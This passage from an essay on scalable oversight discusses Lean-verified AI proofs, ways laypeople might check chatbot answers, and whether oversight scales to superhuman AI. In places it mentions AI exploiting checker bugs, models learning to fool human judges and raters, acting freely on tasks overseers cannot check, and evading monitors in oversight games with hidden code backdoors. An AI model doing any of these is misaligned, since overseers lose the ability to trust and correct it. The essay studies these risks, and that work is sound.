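This question applies to many of the 722 papers, on 372 open problems, that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original ones. OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), but none of them had included Lean code.

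Buzzard found a different problem with about 38 of the 290 theorems that did. Their code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Such code can still mislead in the same way as the genuine quotation that a debater attributed to the wrong alien, because it passes the check without supporting the claim beside it.

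Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured how much people must still read when the kernel checks the proofs. They studied an earlier release from August 2026, in which OpenAI published ten results with complete Lean proofs. The proofs came to 20.6 MB and the statements to 55.6 KB, so a person had to read only about 0.26% of the code. But the statements contained 218 definitions that OpenAI's system had written for the purpose, and a reader would have to compare each one with its standard meaning. OpenAI's records listed the work as "agent-reviewed", meaning an AI had reviewed it. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026), an expert review of another AI-written formalisation, found that definitions were the weakest point.

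One of the ten results was still in dispute after four weeks. Alain Connes had conjectured that certain infinite groups can always be recovered from an algebra built out of them, and OpenAI's model produced different groups with the same algebra. Within a day, a critique appeared claiming that these groups lacked a property the conjecture requires. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, others found an apparent error in it, and some people asked language models which side was right. The critics also claimed to have formalised their objections in Lean with no gaps, according to an abstract that theHigherGeometer (2026) posted on the social network Mathstodon. If Lean is sound, it cannot prove two contradictory statements, so at least one side had proved something other than what it claimed, but Lean's kernel could not determine which side that was.

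The critics said they had traced the construction through 37,000 lines of code. The Riemann proof is more than 400 times as long, yet certifying it took only a day, because experts had agreed in advance on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis. The statement of Connes's conjecture, by contrast, was 223 lines long and included 22 new definitions, and checking it would take a specialist in that kind of algebra who also reads Lean fluently.

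### Whether the matching must be left to people

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program can take over the work of checking whether a formal statement matches an informal question. The program would need a formal version of the question for comparison, and somebody would then have to judge whether that version was faithful. They therefore expect a growing backlog. If the specialists in a field have *H* hours to spare each month and each audit takes *a* hours, they can audit *H/a* statements a month, however many the AI produces. With 40 spare hours and 20-hour audits, they can audit two statements a month.

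The argument shows that no automatic comparison can be conclusive, but automatic checks can still provide evidence. If a definition is right, the known theorems about the thing it defines should be provable from it, and Lean can check those proofs. Buzzard gives the example of an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The AI-written proof depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and he has not met anyone who claims to have checked the hardest of them carefully. He thinks by far the strongest evidence for the statement is that the system proved it, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

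Qualified readers were also less scarce in August than Kallel and El Louadi suggest. Another of the ten results settled a long-standing question about the existence of "non-sofic" groups, and it relied on work by Andreas Thom. Thom (2026), in *On the existence of non-sofic groups*, recalls explaining the result's main ideas on a public forum a few days later. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W∗-superrigidity*, independently disproved Connes's conjecture with a different pair of groups, which he found mainly with AI and then checked himself. He treats OpenAI's construction as sound and explains the principle the two constructions share. The conjecture is therefore false regardless of any doubts about OpenAI's Lean statement. But mathematicians had to read the mathematics to get this far, even with the certificate.

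### Friedman's objection

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified, but in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who gives way only when compelled. Lean automates the sceptic's role, so a mathematician who sees only the certificate has not been through the dialogue. Friedman would not say he knew a result until he had studied it and convinced himself. De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* goes further, arguing that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight. By that standard, Alpöge's code would not yet be a proof.

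Friedman's point also has a practical side. Few people can run the check themselves, so most who believe that Lean accepted the Riemann proof are taking somebody's word for it. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores.

The best answer is that this trust doesn't depend on the source of the proof. An ordinary appeal to authority is only as good as the authority's knowledge and honesty. Here Alpöge and Claude's competence and honesty don't matter, because the kernel checks the code the same way whoever wrote it. People do have to trust the checker, but they can test it on other proofs, rerun it and compare it with rival programs. Agreement among the checkers is also evidence that the proof is correct. Unlike the followers of Goldman's guru, each checker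 works through the proof independently, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in all the others.

The checkers can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in the number of bugs found in the kernel and its rivals in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, which would be judge hacking with a program as the judge. Breitner had not seen an AI try this unless someone explicitly asked it to. He responded to the bugs by writing one of the two checkers that come with a proof of their own reliability. A bug is also easier to deal with than a human bias, because programmers can fix it and then recheck every earlier proof.

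Reading a proof in a journal does not remove the need for trust either. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) reports knowing of no mathematician who has submitted an article with every logical step written out. Readers have to rely on their own or other specialists' judgement that someone could supply the missing steps.

Friedman is still right about understanding. A certificate would give mathematicians good reason to believe that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but no idea why it is true, which is how Hardwig described the layman's position. The missing explanation matters a great deal to people who study mathematics in order to understand it, but less to an overseer, who may only need to know whether to approve an answer.

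### Which lay questions could work this way

In the Riemann case, a person trusts a checker and a short statement instead of the source. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) recommends this as a form of scalable oversight, in which a person checks the short, readable part of an argument and a formal system checks the long, mechanical part. A layperson can benefit only if she can state her question exactly, in terms she understands, and the answer follows logically from things she already accepts.

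Some everyday questions about rules and software meet these conditions. Amazon's cloud computing division uses Lean to verify Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what, according to Lean's website. A small business owner could ask whether her access rules would ever let a former employee open the payroll files. She can understand the question, even though answering it might involve more combinations of rules than she could work through. She would still depend on whoever translated the question into code, a danger that MIT lecture notes call specification risk.

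Most questions that people bring to a chatbot can't be settled by a machine-checked proof. Whether a painkiller is safe for a patient depends on her kidneys and on what happened to other patients, which no one can deduce from axioms. Legal disputes often depend on what a word such as "reasonable" covers, although written rules make legal questions look better suited to proof than medical ones.

A developer could formalise part of the patient's question, such as whether the combination breaks any rule in a published list of drug interactions. The kernel could confirm the answer beyond reasonable doubt, but the patient would still have to trust the list and whoever decided that it applied to someone with weak kidneys. Kallel and El Louadi warn that in regulated fields such as finance, nobody should report passing a mechanical check as settling a question of meaning. The same warning applies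 here, because a patient who saw "formally verified" beside the answer might well think the painkiller was safe.

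## Whether overseers' tools could help ordinary users

Few of the questions people ask a chatbot have answers that a computer can prove. Most users read the answer, perhaps ask a follow-up question, and decide whether to believe it. Zhang and colleagues point out that this arrangement is a consultancy, in which human judges did worse than in a debate in most experiments.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to chatbots, which don't have to defend wrong answers half the time as the consultants did. But as with the consultants, if a chatbot leaves something out, nobody else will bring it up.

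### What users lack

The patient with the painkiller question lacks several things that judges and paid raters had. She has a second chatbot, but nobody has asked it to attack the first one's answer. She also has less time. The people who judged COVID-19 claims for Rahman and colleagues spent about 11 minutes on each, and the contractors who reviewed ChatGPT's code took about 50. Nobody pays her to be right. She probably cares more about her kidneys than a rater cares about a bonus, but people ask chatbots about many less important things, and checking takes effort every time. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans who use chatbots, and only 14 said they always verified the answers.

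The patient has no power over training either. A developer who notices that a critic is winning with spurious objections can change what the critic gets rewarded for, while the patient can only press a thumbs-down button or switch to another product.

She also seldom finds out later whether an answer was right, and this matters. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues gave people 30 difficult two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, then had them discuss five of the questions with an AI assistant. In each of the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback,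 the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Without feedback, participants could not use the track record that Goldman thought might be a novice's best evidence. Their trust also started high and fell only when they had evidence of mistakes, and a user who never gets such evidence has no reason to lower their trust.

### Checks chosen at random

Zhang and colleagues propose a procedure that would let a user question a chatbot without having to trust anything it writes. In their example, a conference organiser's AI assistant has drawn up a schedule and claims it has no conflicts.

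1. Before questioning the AI, the organiser lists every requirement that the schedule has to meet, such as that no speaker is due in two rooms at once.
2. She picks a requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records.
3. If the check fails, she rejects the claim.
4. If it passes, she picks again, and accepts the claim once enough checks have passed. If she runs out of time first, she does not accept it.

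Being persuasive doesn't help an AI here, because its replies can't change the list, the records or the random choice. The organiser may ask other questions, but the answers don't count as evidence.

Suppose there are 20 requirements and the schedule violates 5 of them. A random check then catches a fault a quarter of the time. The chance that a faulty schedule passes 11 checks in a row is

0.75¹¹ = 0.042,

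so 11 passed checks bring the risk of accepting it below 5%. The organiser can also make mistakes. If she wrongly fails 2% of checks, a perfectly sound schedule survives all 11 with probability

0.98¹¹ = 0.80,

and she throws out one good schedule in five.

If the schedule has only one fault, she needs many more checks. Each random check has a one in twenty chance of catching it, and she needs 59 passed checks, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Checking all 20 requirements once would take less work, because random picks can land on the same requirement repeatedly. If she crosses off each requirement as she checks it, she needs 9 checks for at least a 95% chance of finding one of five faults, and 19 if there is only one.

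Zhang and colleagues consider an organiser who is checking a schedule with 100 requirements and carries out 90% of checks correctly. She doesn't know how many faults there are, so a guarantee has to hold even if there is only one. She would need more than 300 passed checks for that, and they suppose she has time for 20.

Random checks work far better when any error, however small, shows up in a large share of the possible checks. Suppose an AI multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, and gives the result as C. The user picks a random column *t* of zeros and ones and compares A(B*t*) with C*t*, which takes much less arithmetic than multiplying A by B. If even one number in C is wrong, the two results differ for at least half of the possible columns. When the arithmetic is reliable, a wrong C has at most a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of passing five such checks.

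The patient's question has neither advantage. She could check whether the leaflet warns against the combination and whether the dose is within the stated limit, but she has no complete list of the ways two drugs can be unsafe together, and she would need a pharmacist to write one. With this procedure, a layperson can do the checking only after someone who understands the subject has decided what to check.

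Zhang and colleagues had one model defend an answer while a weaker model, in place of a person, challenged whatever seemed weakest in its case. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers unchanged and 15% of its wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, it accepted a smaller share of the correct answers (25%) than of the wrong ones (32%). The weaker model did not draw its challenges at random from a complete list, so these results do not test the guarantee. They are closer to what happens when a user asks a chatbot probing questions.

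### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, led from the University of Oxford, that tested the patient's situation more directly. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK up to two medical scenarios each, to handle as if they were at home. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

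The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth could use anything they would normally use at home. Participants chose one of five levels of care and named the conditions behind their choice. Naming a single relevant condition counted as correct.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
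| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Participants using a chatbot named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, whichever model they had. Participants without a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. Most of them used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

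Some of the loss occurred before the chatbot answered. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out important information. Participants supplied more of it later in only 7 of those 16. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

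More of the loss occurred after the chatbot had answered. The models named a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, so about half or more of the participants who saw a correct suggestion failed to use it. On average, the chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 39% were correct, barely better than if they had chosen from the chatbot's suggestions at random. One participant tested the suggestions by holding back some of the symptoms and later checking whether the suggested conditions fitted them.

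The models in the 2024 trial could already name a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the whole scenario, so more medical knowledge could have added little on that measure. Current models are far more capable, but they would help users more by asking about missing symptoms and making their most important suggestion hard to overlook. Bean and colleagues expect patient-facing AI to need doctors' interviewing skills, because patients may not know which symptoms matter.

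They also had GPT-4o play the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, much more often than people did, and their scores on each scenario were unrelated to people's. A developer who had tested a medical chatbot only on simulated patients would have missed most of the problem.

### When checking does more harm than good

Most tools for overseers deal only with the last stage of this process, in which somebody judges an answer. Whether they would help there depends on how often the chatbot is right to begin with. Let *r* be the share of its answers that are right, *w* the share of right answers that a tool leads the user to reject, and *c* the share of wrong answers that it leads her to catch. Compared with accepting everything, the tool reduces mistakes only if

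(1 − *r*) × *c* > *r* × *w*.

Suppose the chatbot is right 90% of the time and the tool makes the user reject 5% of its right answers. This adds mistakes in 4.5% of cases, so the tool has to catch more than 45% of the wrong answers to reduce mistakes overall. If the chatbot is right only 60% of the time, the tool has to catch more than 7.5%. Debate experiments usually present a right answer and a wrong one and give the judge no prior reason to favour either, which makes help look more valuable than it would be with a chatbot that is seldom wrong.

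Accepting a wrong answer can be worse than rejecting a correct one, though, because the patient may damage her kidneys rather than just have to ring a pharmacist. Users who get no help accept most wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants gave the same answer as ChatGPT in 9 of the 13 cases where its first answer was wrong.

### A critic model

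A developer could have another model review each answer and show the user the most serious objection. AI critics helped reviewers find more flaws in summaries and code, but those reviewers could consult the original text or run the program. Many users have no comparable way to check an answer, so they would have to trust either the critic or the chatbot.

Research on second opinions suggests how users might respond. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that a second opinion that disagreed with an AI made people rely on the AI less, whether or not the AI was right. That raises *c* and *w* together, which is a bad trade-off when the chatbot is usually right. The paper also cites a more encouraging result, in which inconsistencies within a single explanation made people rely less on wrong answers specifically. When a critic points to a contradiction,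 the user can see it for herself.

Some evidence also favours asking another AI. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who used a chatbot to look for information were more accurate if they had interacted with it for longer or had visited more AI sources elsewhere. Visiting non-AI sources had almost no association with accuracy. These are correlations, and people who consult several AI systems may differ in other ways from those who don't.

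A critic requires the developer to run a model a second time and the user to read another paragraph. It is most likely to fail when it is missing the same information as the chatbot, such as the fact that the patient has weak kidneys. A critic might therefore be more useful before the chatbot answers, when it could point out which missing facts would change the answer. The patient can try this herself by asking either chatbot what other information it would need.

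### Arguments for both sides

Two-sided displays have the best evidence of helping ordinary people, because the judges in the COVID-19 and science debates were members of the public with no special skills. Rahman and colleagues also found that when a single consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who began with the right one, the judge ended up wrong in 51% of sessions. Judges with mainstream views switched from right to wrong in 23% of all consultancies and 9% of debates.

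People who were unsure at the start seemed to benefit most. Judges whose initial confidence was 40 or less out of 100 were right 77% of the time after a debate and 56% after a consultancy. Carro and colleagues found a difference in the same direction between less and more confident judges, but it was only about 4 points and could have been due to chance. If the pattern is real, it is good news for chatbot users, who often consult chatbots because they are unsure.

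The main drawback is reading time. The science debates ran to as many as 600 words, which is a lot to read while standing in a pharmacy. A shorter version might work nearly as well, because several experiments found that rebuttals added little to the opening arguments. A debate with one brief statement for each answer would be about as long as many chatbot replies.

Showing both sides can mislead users, because the wrong answer is also argued well. Judges of the COVID-19 debates were right 70% of the time. If users did equally well at judging debates from a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would do better to believe the chatbot's own answer. A developer should therefore show both sides only when the model is unsure or when good sources conflict. The patient's question meets this condition, because her two chatbots disagree and at least one of them must be wrong.

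### Quotations that users can check

A chatbot could support each important claim with a quotation from a named source, and software could confirm that the source contains it. Such quotations helped judges answer questions about stories they couldn't see. They also helped people check sentences written by Gemini, and didn't mislead them when the AI was wrong. In Bean and colleagues' trial, the group without chatbots succeeded, which also suggests that laypeople can do fairly well with a page from an authority they trust.

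Quotations also require less effort from users than links do. The eight chatbot users Warren and colleagues interviewed tended to prefer excerpts to bare links because they could see which words supported a claim. One said that if she was in a rush, she would click on a source but probably not read it. Several had followed links to pages that didn't exist.

Checking quotations about medicines takes little work, because leaflets and prescribing guidelines are short, public and fairly stable, and matching a quotation to its source is simple. On other subjects, somebody has to decide which sources count, as the judges of the COVID-19 debates had to. Marchal and colleagues want AI systems to have technical means of tracing where their information came from. This would expose an invented quotation, but the user would still have to judge whether a genuine one came from a reliable source and answered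 her question.

Retrieving information also helps users less than showing it to them. Command R+ searched the web before it answered, yet its users named no more relevant conditions than users of the other chatbots. Some people take the presence of a source as evidence. An interviewee in Warren and colleagues' study said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". The most likely failure is therefore that users see a quotation mark or a link beside a claim and don't read the source.

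### Pooled votes

Taking a majority vote among people who had judged the same science debate improved accuracy, but a patient can't gather a panel for every question. Voting makes more sense for claims that many users ask about, since a developer could collect the verdicts once and show everyone the result. It would not help with questions that depend on the individual patient, such as how well her kidneys work.

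Taking a majority vote among chatbots is fast and cheap, but it helps less when they make the same errors. If three chatbots were each right 80% of the time, their majority would be right about 90% of the time if their errors were unrelated, but only 80% if they all made the same errors. The user would see more unanimous answers in the second case, even though the majority would be right less often. Adding more models may not help. When Carro and colleagues increased their panels of AI judges from three to seven, accuracy did not significantly improve.

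People seem to give agreement weight even when it deserves none. Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that combined a photograph with the car's specifications. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from each separately. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two separate assessments agreed. Agreement was therefore worthless as evidence, like the follower's endorsement of the guru in Goldman's example. Participants who saw the assessments agree still followed the advice more often, while seeing them disagree did not change their decisions.

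Disagreement can also reassure people for the wrong reason. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), participants saw ten answers from a model to the same question. Several checked the answers against each other and took similar ones as a sign of reliability. But one participant thought that differing answers showed how much the model knew, whether or not all of its facts were true.

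### A confidence threshold

A user could also act only on answers that meet a confidence threshold. Her own confidence is a poor guide after a conversation with one chatbot, but the chatbot could report its confidence instead. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 79% of people considered it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice.

Warren and colleagues then tested such reports on 5,151 people. Each saw a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, and the wrong dose was five times the correct one. The researchers attached signs of high or low confidence to both right and wrong answers. On a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), high-confidence answers averaged 3.77 and low-confidence answers 3.62. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62.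 The confidence label and the answer's accuracy therefore had similarly small effects on people's ratings. Even answers marked as low-confidence were rated above the middle of the scale on average.

One reason may be that people disagree about what the number means. In the interviews, some took it as the chance that the answer was right and others as the share of the answer that came from its source. One thought that high confidence meant the AI had already checked its work, so she wouldn't need to.

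A developer can avoid this problem by using the model's confidence, without showing it to the user, to decide when to add the other tools or refer the user to a professional. In Jain and colleagues' study, the assistant that checked Gemini's sentences had low confidence in 15% of its verdicts. Only about 60% of those were right, compared with about 92% of the rest. Arguments for both sides and quotations would be worth a user's time for the low-confidence verdicts, where catching even a few errors outweighs some needless rejections. The remaining risk is that users would see no warning beside the roughly 8% of more confident verdicts that were wrong.

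## How far findings about laypeople carry over to superhuman AI

A patient who can't decide which of two chatbots to believe can call a pharmacist. If an AI knew more about drugs than any pharmacist, the pharmacist would need help too, but would have no one more expert to call. Cotra saw no particular reason why a method that works with laypeople would stop working at that point. Whether she was right depends on how closely the pharmacist's position would resemble the patient's.

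### What no experiment has combined

The table compares some of the main experiments to the supervision of an AI that surpasses every expert. "Time" means the judges could probably have found the answer themselves with more time. The fourth column covers only training or selection within the study, since nearly all chatbots have had some RLHF.

| Study | Answer key | Judge's disadvantage | Source trained to win approval | Judges |
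|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes and colleagues | Yes | Skill | No | People |
| Anthropic (2022) | Yes | Information and skill | No | People |
| Michael and colleagues | Yes | Information | No | People |
| Khan and colleagues | Yes | Information | Drafts selected | People and models |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | Yes | Information or skill | No | Models |
| Wen and colleagues | Yes | Time | Yes | People |
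| Kirchner and colleagues | Yes | Time | Yes | People and models |
| Rahman and colleagues | Yes | Information | No | People and models |
| Carro and colleagues | Yes | Information | No | People and models |
| Elasky and colleagues | Yes | Skill | No | Models |
| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Yes | Skill | Yes | Models |
| Superhuman AI | No | Information and skill | Probably | People, with AI help |

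None of these studies combines human judges, a skill gap and a source trained to win approval. Wen and colleagues came close, but their evaluators were more capable than the model and lacked only time. Still, if a small model learned to fool people who could have worked out the answer, a more capable one could presumably fool people who couldn't.

Findings that judges fail therefore carry over better than findings that they succeed. A judge who accepts false arguments from a weak source will probably accept them from a strong one too, but may miss a strong source's mistakes even after catching a weak one's. This doesn't apply when an experiment failed because the AI was weak. For example, results from the consultant that claimed 14 is less than 5 are little evidence about debates between better models.

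Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of AI debate, thinks that current models are also too weak to reveal some of the problems. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he pointed out that people can debate for hours and make hundreds of points, while models stop reasoning well after a few exchanges. In comments on an online forum, Irving wrote that later experiments on scalable oversight have lacked the power to detect obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that nobody can find. Finding no such arguments in a short debate between today's models is only weak evidence that longer debates between better models won't contain them.

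### Why judging might remain possible

The case for optimism starts from the idea that judging an answer is easier than producing it. Leike thinks this holds across many fields. Most people can tell which smartphone they prefer but couldn't build one, and anyone can see who won a game of chess without understanding the winner's strategy. He concedes some exceptions. For example, signing your name is easier than telling whether a given scribble is your signature.

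In the same talk, Leike describes how AI help could grow along with AI ability. He sorts tasks into levels:

1. People can reliably evaluate the work by themselves.
2. People can reliably evaluate the work with an assistant that was trained only on level-one tasks.
3. People can reliably evaluate the work with an assistant that was trained on level-two tasks, and so on upwards.

If people can confirm a reported bug, then finding bugs is a level-one task. Writing a large program is a level-two task, because people can judge the program with the help of a bug-finder. Leike hopes to apply this to research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Level two would include any research with no flaw that people could confirm once someone pointed it out.

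There is a mathematical precedent for a weak judge checking a much stronger source. A member of Leike's audience brought up a 1990 theorem about interactive proofs, in which a checker asks randomly chosen follow-up questions. Such a checker could become convinced that White can force a win in a chess position without knowing how. But the proof works by translating the claim into statements about polynomials, and the speaker had looked for an equivalent for ordinary arguments and not found one.

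Leike also points out that people already have to evaluate experts on subjects they don't know. Anyone who runs a company has to judge the work of all its specialists to decide where to spend money. Another listener told Leike that he often hears physicists make claims about quantum gravity that he doesn't really understand, and that he has learned to get two of them to argue with each other. He is in the position of Goldman's novice with two experts, and he uses a form of debate to deal with it.

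Irving finds a similar lesson in politics. As majority leader of the US Senate, Lyndon Johnson could choose when to call a vote, so he watched senators come and go and called it when enough of those present supported him. Irving thinks that a rival who knew the rules equally well would have told everyone what Johnson was doing, and that the Senate could then have changed the rule.

These comparisons provide good evidence that people can supervise specialists who know more than they do when results come in later, but much less evidence that people can supervise an AI that reasons better than everyone who checks it. The other senators didn't need Johnson's mastery of procedure, because anybody could understand the trick once somebody described it. Companies eventually find out whether a product sells or a bridge stands, so their managers have the track records that Goldman considered a novice's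 best evidence. And a manager is usually about as clever as the specialists she supervises, though she knows less about their work.

Leike expects institutions to do worse at the higher levels, and he doubts that anyone has a good system for telling which economic policies work. He also warns that, under his scheme, a model may be better than its supervisors at telling which level a task belongs to. If it recognised a task as too hard for them to check, it could do anything on that task. He says that knowing when to trust the assistant is a core part of the scheme that is still unresolved.

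### Wentworth's ignorant client

*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain why nobody can do this, but the client concludes it is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks the sketch is too optimistic, because it assumes the client has managed to hire a real expert.

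He argues that it takes some expertise to distinguish an expert from a confident impostor, so raters without it can't reliably reward expert work in RLHF. They also don't try to correct their mistakes, because they don't notice them. Repeating the experiment, which is how researchers hoped to improve sandwiching methods, only helps people who can see that something has gone wrong.

Wentworth illustrates this with an organisation that asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its plan. The model predicts what text would follow the question on the internet. A team examines the inside of the model and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, so the boss trusts the answer. Nobody has lied, but the answer has nothing to do with whether the plan will work. Debate experiments don't test for this mistake, because they give the judge a sensible question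 and two answers, one of them right. The patient has a milder form of the problem if she doesn't know that the state of her kidneys matters.

Wentworth expects better design to help somewhat. Pilots of one aircraft kept retracting the landing gear by accident because its lever was identical to the one for the flaps, and the designers fixed this by attaching a small rubber wheel to the landing gear lever. They could do this only because they knew what the mistake was, and someone who designs a tool for overseers also has to know which mistakes to prevent. He therefore mainly advises people who plan to delegate alignment research to learn more about alignment themselves. He expects even partial knowledge to reduce the risk of missing an error, though not to a comfortable level.

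A reviewer of the essay replied that Wentworth hadn't dealt with the main reason for hope, that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. If that were generally false, someone who solved alignment would be no better at convincing others than someone with a wrong solution. Leike makes the same point and adds that researchers would otherwise have to wait for everybody to have the same good idea independently.

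This reply is good for experts but weaker for laypeople. Researchers can often recognise a good idea in their own field because they have spent years learning what a bad one looks like. A layperson hasn't, and if an AI develops ideas that take years of study to follow, researchers will be in the same position as the layperson. The reply does show that Wentworth's conclusion is too strong as a general rule. Judges who had never seen a story still told true answers about it from false ones, and even a judge who could solve only an eighth of a set of logic puzzles benefited from a critic. In these cases the judge could check the decisive point.

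### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026 Yudkowsky and Irving debated these questions for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. They began by taking turns stating beliefs the other might reject, and each showed how much he disagreed by the height of his hand. Yudkowsky said he expected "superalignment", the alignment of AI far more capable than people, to be beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*).

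Yudkowsky has argued that an AI would have to surpass humanity's best researchers to solve the problem, and that nobody could trust such an AI until someone had solved it. On this view, better judges don't help much, because people need them most when a single failure could be disastrous.

Irving is more hopeful, though he does not think present methods are good enough. He told 80,000 Hours that he expects "some notion of phase shift" as AI passes human ability, and that there is no data yet from beyond that point. He compared a model in training to a Go program that practises against one opponent of fixed strength. The program learns moves that work only against that opponent, then loses badly to a strong player. Irving, a good amateur, has noticed his own game get worse in the same way when he plays too many weak opponents. An unaided human judge is also an opponent of fixed strength, so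 a model that trains against one for long enough will learn whatever works on that judge.

Irving has disagreed about this with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, since they both worked at OpenAI. Around 2018, Amodei expected that a model trained on good behaviour would keep behaving well as it became more capable. Irving's doubts come partly from a later chatbot at DeepMind that had learned to avoid racist remarks when it answered factual questions. When his team also trained it to write poetry, it would write racist poems.

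Irving hopes that a model that behaves well enough at around human level will help supervise its successors and move them closer to good behaviour. If the first model isn't good enough, or the training method is wrong, the same process could move them further from it. He doesn't know which will happen. He wants to study the question with mathematical models of superhuman AI, small experiments designed around particular obstacles, and the most capable AI models available. He and Yudkowsky disagree about whether people can solve the problem in time, but Irving accepts much of what Yudkowsky's argument requires about the existing evidence.

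Paul Christiano, who worked on OpenAI's physics debates, takes an intermediate position. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he says he expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models. But he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

### Errors outside the sample

In 2021, Yudkowsky had warned that a method might work only in the kinds of situations where researchers had developed it. Some arithmetic shows why even a very good experimental result might not allay this worry. Suppose a judge gets 300 verdicts right in a row. If his true error rate were 1%, the probability of such a run would be

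0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049,

so researchers could be fairly confident that he errs less than 1% of the time. But this applies only to cases like the ones they sampled. A debater that has trained against the judge doesn't choose its arguments at random. If the judge holds a misconception that matters in one ordinary question out of a thousand, the experiment will probably miss it, and the debater may learn to bring it up every time.

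People may fail to anticipate some of these errors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which Irving co-wrote, gives the example of an AI agent testing whether another model schemes against its developers. The agent might name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer used to human mistakes may not look for it.

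In conversation, AI may already be more persuasive than any human debater in the oversight experiments. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and world championship debaters, some of whom chose their issues, did research in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, and were nearly three times as effective as canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

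The AI's advantage seems to come from presenting more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that was limited to human speed and message length. Most of the debate experiments limited how much each side could write, which may have removed much of a persuasive AI's advantage. A developer can impose the same limits on a debate between models, but a chatbot that talks freely with a patient has none. Michael and colleagues' human consultants, who convinced people of a falsehood 40% of the time, may therefore understate what a persuasive AI could do. But a more persuasive AI isn't necessarily more misleading, since a better advocate for the truth would also be more persuasive.

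### How oversight changes with the gap in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight deteriorates as the gap in ability grows. They modeled oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger model that tries to evade oversight. Each player has a general Elo rating and a separate one for the game. The game rating stays flat while a player is too weak to do the task at all, then rises with general ability, and levels off once extra ability no longer helps.

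The games were debate, the party game Mafia (in which players try to identify a hidden enemy), a game about backdoors hidden in computer code, and a war game. The researchers used the results to estimate how well oversight would work in a chain. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. When the final model was 400 points above the first overseer, the estimated chances of success were:

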